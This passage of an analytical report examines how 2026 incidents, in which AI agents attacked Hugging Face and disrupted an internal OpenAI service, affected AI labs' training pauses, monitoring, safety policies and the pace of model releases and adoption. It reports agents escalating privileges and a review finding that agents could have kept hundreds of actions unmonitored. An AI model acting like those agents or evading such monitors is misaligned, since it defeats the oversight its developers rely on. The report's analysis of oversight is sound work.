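Permanent safeguards might slow a company more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of hardware, that leaves about 83 per cent for the models' own work. Over a year, the loss equals stopping that work for about two months. The company could avoid this slowdown by buying more processors.

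OpenAI also says that its stricter research environments have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later introduced "safety cases", which require evidence that a model is behaving as intended throughout training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a policy statement of 18 November, says OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow releases. OpenAI attributes the delays to its response to misbehaving agents and more dangerous models, though it may benefit from looking careful.

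Anthropic is trying out another ongoing delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Its researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. He proposes 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

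### Responses from governments and investors

On 29 September the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing. The government can't enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire study its internal models and safeguards. OpenAI says this supports its commitments under the accord. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

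Under the agreements, outside assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

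State governments have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI, and California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations yet, but the lawsuit could affect releases before any judgment, because OpenAI knows that its internal records on the next model may become evidence.

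Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wants rules to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He didn't propose specific thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency. Such a law would apply to every leading developer, so a company could no longer lose its place to a rival just because it had been more cautious.

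Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced its six-week delay, WPXI reports. An index company was adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. But it is some evidence that they didn't see the delay as a serious commercial loss.

### Why the brakes may not hold

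The companies write most of these rules for themselves and can change them. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is when a pause would set the company back most. If several developers are close together, none of them may have a large enough lead to pause.

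OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must confirm this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far standards can fall in a single step, but standards could still fall repeatedly if several companies have the same exception.

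Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a pause has taken place. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next pretraining run, and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. The post still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic told prospective investors in an October document that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences.

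The same post notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability, and two more models followed in November. These releases are consistent with the training delay, since a company can sell finished models while it postpones the next one. Customers may notice the delay only months later, if at all. The post also reports that Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. By that account, restricting a finished model set Anthropic back more than delaying training did, and Anthropic decided on the restriction before any of the summer's incidents.

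A company also can't respond to an incident it hasn't recognised. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after agents had disrupted one of its internal services. Staff blocked a known route for gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and resumed the hacking evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face began six days later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The Standard adds that staff had struggled to keep up with data from several fast-running evaluations.

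OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. Its monitoring system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A newer control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If everything works as planned, an agent that triggers one of these serious alerts could continue for about an hour after the system first flags it, compared with the two and a half days that agents spent inside Hugging Face.

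That hour starts only if the monitors notice the agent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

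## How fast AI was deployed before and after the 2026 incidents

The pauses and restrictions of 2026 cost OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks, but that doesn't show whether AI as a whole spread more slowly. No single number captures the pace of deployment. Four rough measures each cover part of it:

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time between record-setting releases | How soon a better model overtakes the best one | How many people use either |
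| Time from internal use to public release | How long a developer keeps a model to itself | How much work the model does for staff in the meantime |
| Adoption by people and firms | How many use AI at all | How much they use it, and how capable it is |
| Lag of open-weight models | How long before anyone can download a model as good as the best closed one | Who has the hardware to run it |

These measures can move in opposite directions, as when a developer keeps a model from the public but uses it more itself.

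### Time between records

Epoch AI measured how long each model led its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes at the top up to June 2026, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, the longest of any model after GPT-4.

A later edition, with data Epoch downloaded on 1 September 2026, shows seven new records between the releases of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, an average of one every 44 days. The next record came 84 days later, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra beat it within two days, scoring 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

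According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), those two models now top the index. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the next record came at most 67 days after GPT-6 Astra. That makes at least three records in the 153 days after Fable 5, or at least one every 51 days on average.

The 84-day gap in the summer began a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is not clearly an effect of the incidents. Its length depends on a difference of less than a point. In Epoch's earlier edition, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, so Fable 5 did not set a record. In the September edition, Fable 5 did set one, with 162.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7. If Fable 5 had not counted as a record, the gap would have lasted 131 days. Epoch recalculates every score as it adds results, and it counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well inside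 the margin of error.

Fable 5.2 also led a rival index in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The gaps on that index can change even when no one releases a model. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, reports that Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank to two points and then to nothing within a week in September because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

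An overall record may also matter little to a particular customer. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

### Releases since July

The table lists the main releases. The dates come from Epoch, OpenAI and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup by a small technology site that took its dates from the vendors.

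| Month | Main releases | Incidents and responses |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9th), Kimi K3 (16th), Claude Opus 5 (24th) | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their models |
| August | Qwen 3.8 Max (2nd), Grok 4.6 (12th), Gemini 3.7 Flash and a new DeepSeek V4 Pro (13th) | Both companies pause some training |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1st), GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 (22nd), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) | OpenAI pauses again |
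| October | GPT-6 for all ChatGPT users (from the 7th), Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Terra (26th) | OpenAI resumes training |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th), Gemini 4 Carbon (10th), Hydrogen (12th) and Neon (18th), Qwen4-Max (16th), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) | Anthropic announces a delay to its next training run |

Releases became more frequent in the autumn. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 44 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them since 7 October. That is one every 3.6 days since 7 October, compared with one every 8.7 days earlier in the year. The newspaper was writing about a burst of releases, so it had a reason to choose a period that made the contrast large. Small, cheap models also count the same as flagships in this total.

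### From internal use to public release

Developers rarely say when their staff start using a new model, so there is no proper data series for the second measure. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, about four months. OpenAI was already restricting internal work on Astra on 7 August, so staff had the model for at least 27 days before its release on 3 September. Mythos's delay came before the summer's incidents and Astra's came after them, but Astra's may have been longer than 27 days, and two cases can't establish a trend.

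A model can have effects well before the public gets it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws before its wider release, so measuring deployment from the public release would miss this use. Epoch says AI appears to be finding flaws at scale, though the timing alone doesn't show how many of them Mythos found.

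### Adoption by people and firms

In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18 per cent of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026, a rise of half a percentage point a month. A firm where one employee uses a chatbot counts the same in these figures as a bank running thousands of agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier.

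Neither series covers the period after the incidents, because the Census figures stop in July and McKinsey published in August. Later Census figures may not quickly show whether the incidents slowed adoption. Adoption would reach about 24 per cent in November if it kept growing at the same rate, and about 23 per cent if the incidents had halved that rate. A survey would need an error well below one percentage point to detect the difference.

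Later reports show who had access to the best models, but not who used them. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra was available with a $20 monthly subscription, while Fable 5.1 required one costing at least $100. By November Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that the new model mistakenly blocks about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests.

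In the months after the disclosures, companies widened access to general models but kept access narrow for models meant for hacking, which have the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has approved. OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser in testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

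### The lag of open-weight models

Developers can't recall published weights, so restricting a closed model keeps similar abilities out of general circulation at most until open-weight models catch up. Epoch estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points on its index.

The September edition allows a rough update. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days earlier, so the lag was a little over four months. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5, the best closed model at the time. When GPT-6 Astra came out seven weeks later, the gap grew to almost 9 points, although open developers had not slowed down. A change in the lag doesn't mean much until each side has had several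 releases, and there don't appear to be comparable figures for the autumn.

Epoch also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the real gap larger than the index shows. This gap differs from the one between Chinese and American models, because some Chinese models are closed. Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

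### Comparing the months before and after

This evidence comes from observing companies, not from an experiment that gave some of them a misbehaving agent at random and measured how fast the others released models. Several other things that affect the pace of deployment also changed during the same months.

Between September and November, the standard prices of OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models both fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. The cost of completing a given task fell much further. Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6.2 Sol equal to GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, so work that cost $100 in early September cost about $15 eleven weeks later. This drop alone could bring in many new users.

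OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two models ran at different settings and that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

Companies were also raising money. Anthropic completed its public share sale in November at $83 a share, raising about $93.5 billion, and sold about $26 billion more privately to seven companies, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter. Hindustan Times said Fable 5.2 gave Anthropic momentum before the sale. A company about to sell shares has good reason to show investors a new model, regardless of how its agents behaved in the summer.

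One crude check is to compare OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, with Google, which was not involved. The dividing line is 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged its part. The counts come from Amar Ujala's lists, with Epoch's dates for the models near the line:

| Developer | 1 January to 21 July (202 days) | 22 July to 18 November (120 days) | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 models | 7 models | Up 68% |
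| Google | 5 models | 6 models | Up 102% |

Both companies released models more often after the disclosure, and Google's rate increased more. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's own incident sped up its releases. But the incident may still have slowed OpenAI compared with what it would otherwise have done, or the publicity may have encouraged every developer. The numbers are also so small that one more release by OpenAI would have made its increase 92 per cent.

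### What the measures could have detected

Epoch's trend gives a better idea of how large an effect would have had to be to be noticeable. The trend, which rises 14 points a year, predicted that a record-setting model on 3 September would score 165.3, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, within a point of the prediction, although International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap".

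The interval runs from 3.3 points below the trend, or about 12 weeks of progress, to 5.5 points above it, or about 20 weeks. A single new model would therefore stand out only if it was about three months late or nearly five months early. The index could not have detected a two-week pause in all progress, which would lower the score by about half a point, or a six-week pause, which would lower it by 1.6 points.

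A lasting change in speed is easier to detect, but detecting it takes time. In December 2025, Epoch reported that progress had accelerated from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, 20 months earlier. If the rate had doubled on 9 June 2026, the index would have been 3.3 points above the trend by 3 September, well inside the interval. By mid-November it would have been about 6 points above, roughly at the interval's upper limit.

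A collapse in releases after the summer would therefore have been visible in the data, and there is no sign of one. The data can't rule out a delay of a few weeks or a small acceleration caused by publicity. Adoption, the measure closest to what most people mean by the spread of AI, can't yet be compared before and after the incidents.

### Institutions as the limit

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people and organisations set the pace of deployment. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the much slower process of firms changing how they work. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity.

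Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having tried AI from relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but estimates of the share of working hours involving it ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill or ruin people, because buyers and regulators want evidence that a system is reliable.

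Some of the 2026 data fit this view. The top score on Epoch's index rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June and stayed there in July. By the rule of thumb that every five points double the length of task a model can complete, that length grew about 3.7 times. From November to July, the share of American firms using AI grew by just over a fifth. The two figures use different units, so comparing them shows only that adoption doesn't jump whenever capability does. McKinsey's survey also fits this view, since the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent while more firms scaled up agents.

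One reason may be that when a model falls short of the standard a firm expects of its employees, the firm has to check the model's output and redesign jobs around its weaknesses, which takes longer than buying a subscription. In Hong's test, Epoch gave six models, including the top two on its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

On this view, a surprising ability does little to spread AI until someone builds it into a product and other people reorganise their work around it. Incidents affect deployment mainly by changing how much people trust AI. A hospital that reads about the Hugging Face attack might delay deploying agents by a year, while a programmer who already relies on one keeps using it. The effects of an incident should therefore appear first in surveys of regulated industries, perhaps only after a year or more.

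### AI-assisted research as the driver

AI companies increasingly say that AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, said that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The best outside support for this view is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI.

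Other evidence is less favourable. GPT-6 Astra's ordinary score would be unexpected if AI had already made progress much faster across the industry, although the calculation above shows that a recent doubling of the pace might not be visible yet. In July 2026, Epoch reported that models playing a complex board game repeatedly showed little sign of learning from experience, an ability that seems necessary for long research projects. Even if a model leads a quarter of the research work, the whole company may not become a quarter faster, because the remaining work may take just as long as before.

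If this view is right, surprises inside AI companies matter far more than those that reach the news. A model that unexpectedly became good at designing experiments would bring forward every later model, even if the public never used it. Misbehaviour would also delay the developer more if it had to stop using the AI. If AI doubles the speed of research, a developer that goes without it for 11 days loses as much progress as if it had stopped all research for five and a half days. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the loss is equivalent to stopping for nearly ten days.

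Both views can be right because they concern different measures. AI-assisted research could shorten the time between records while the share of firms using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month. AI companies would then be using much more capable models internally than most of their customers had learnt to work with. A surprising agent would have its largest effects on this internal use, which the Census Bureau doesn't track.
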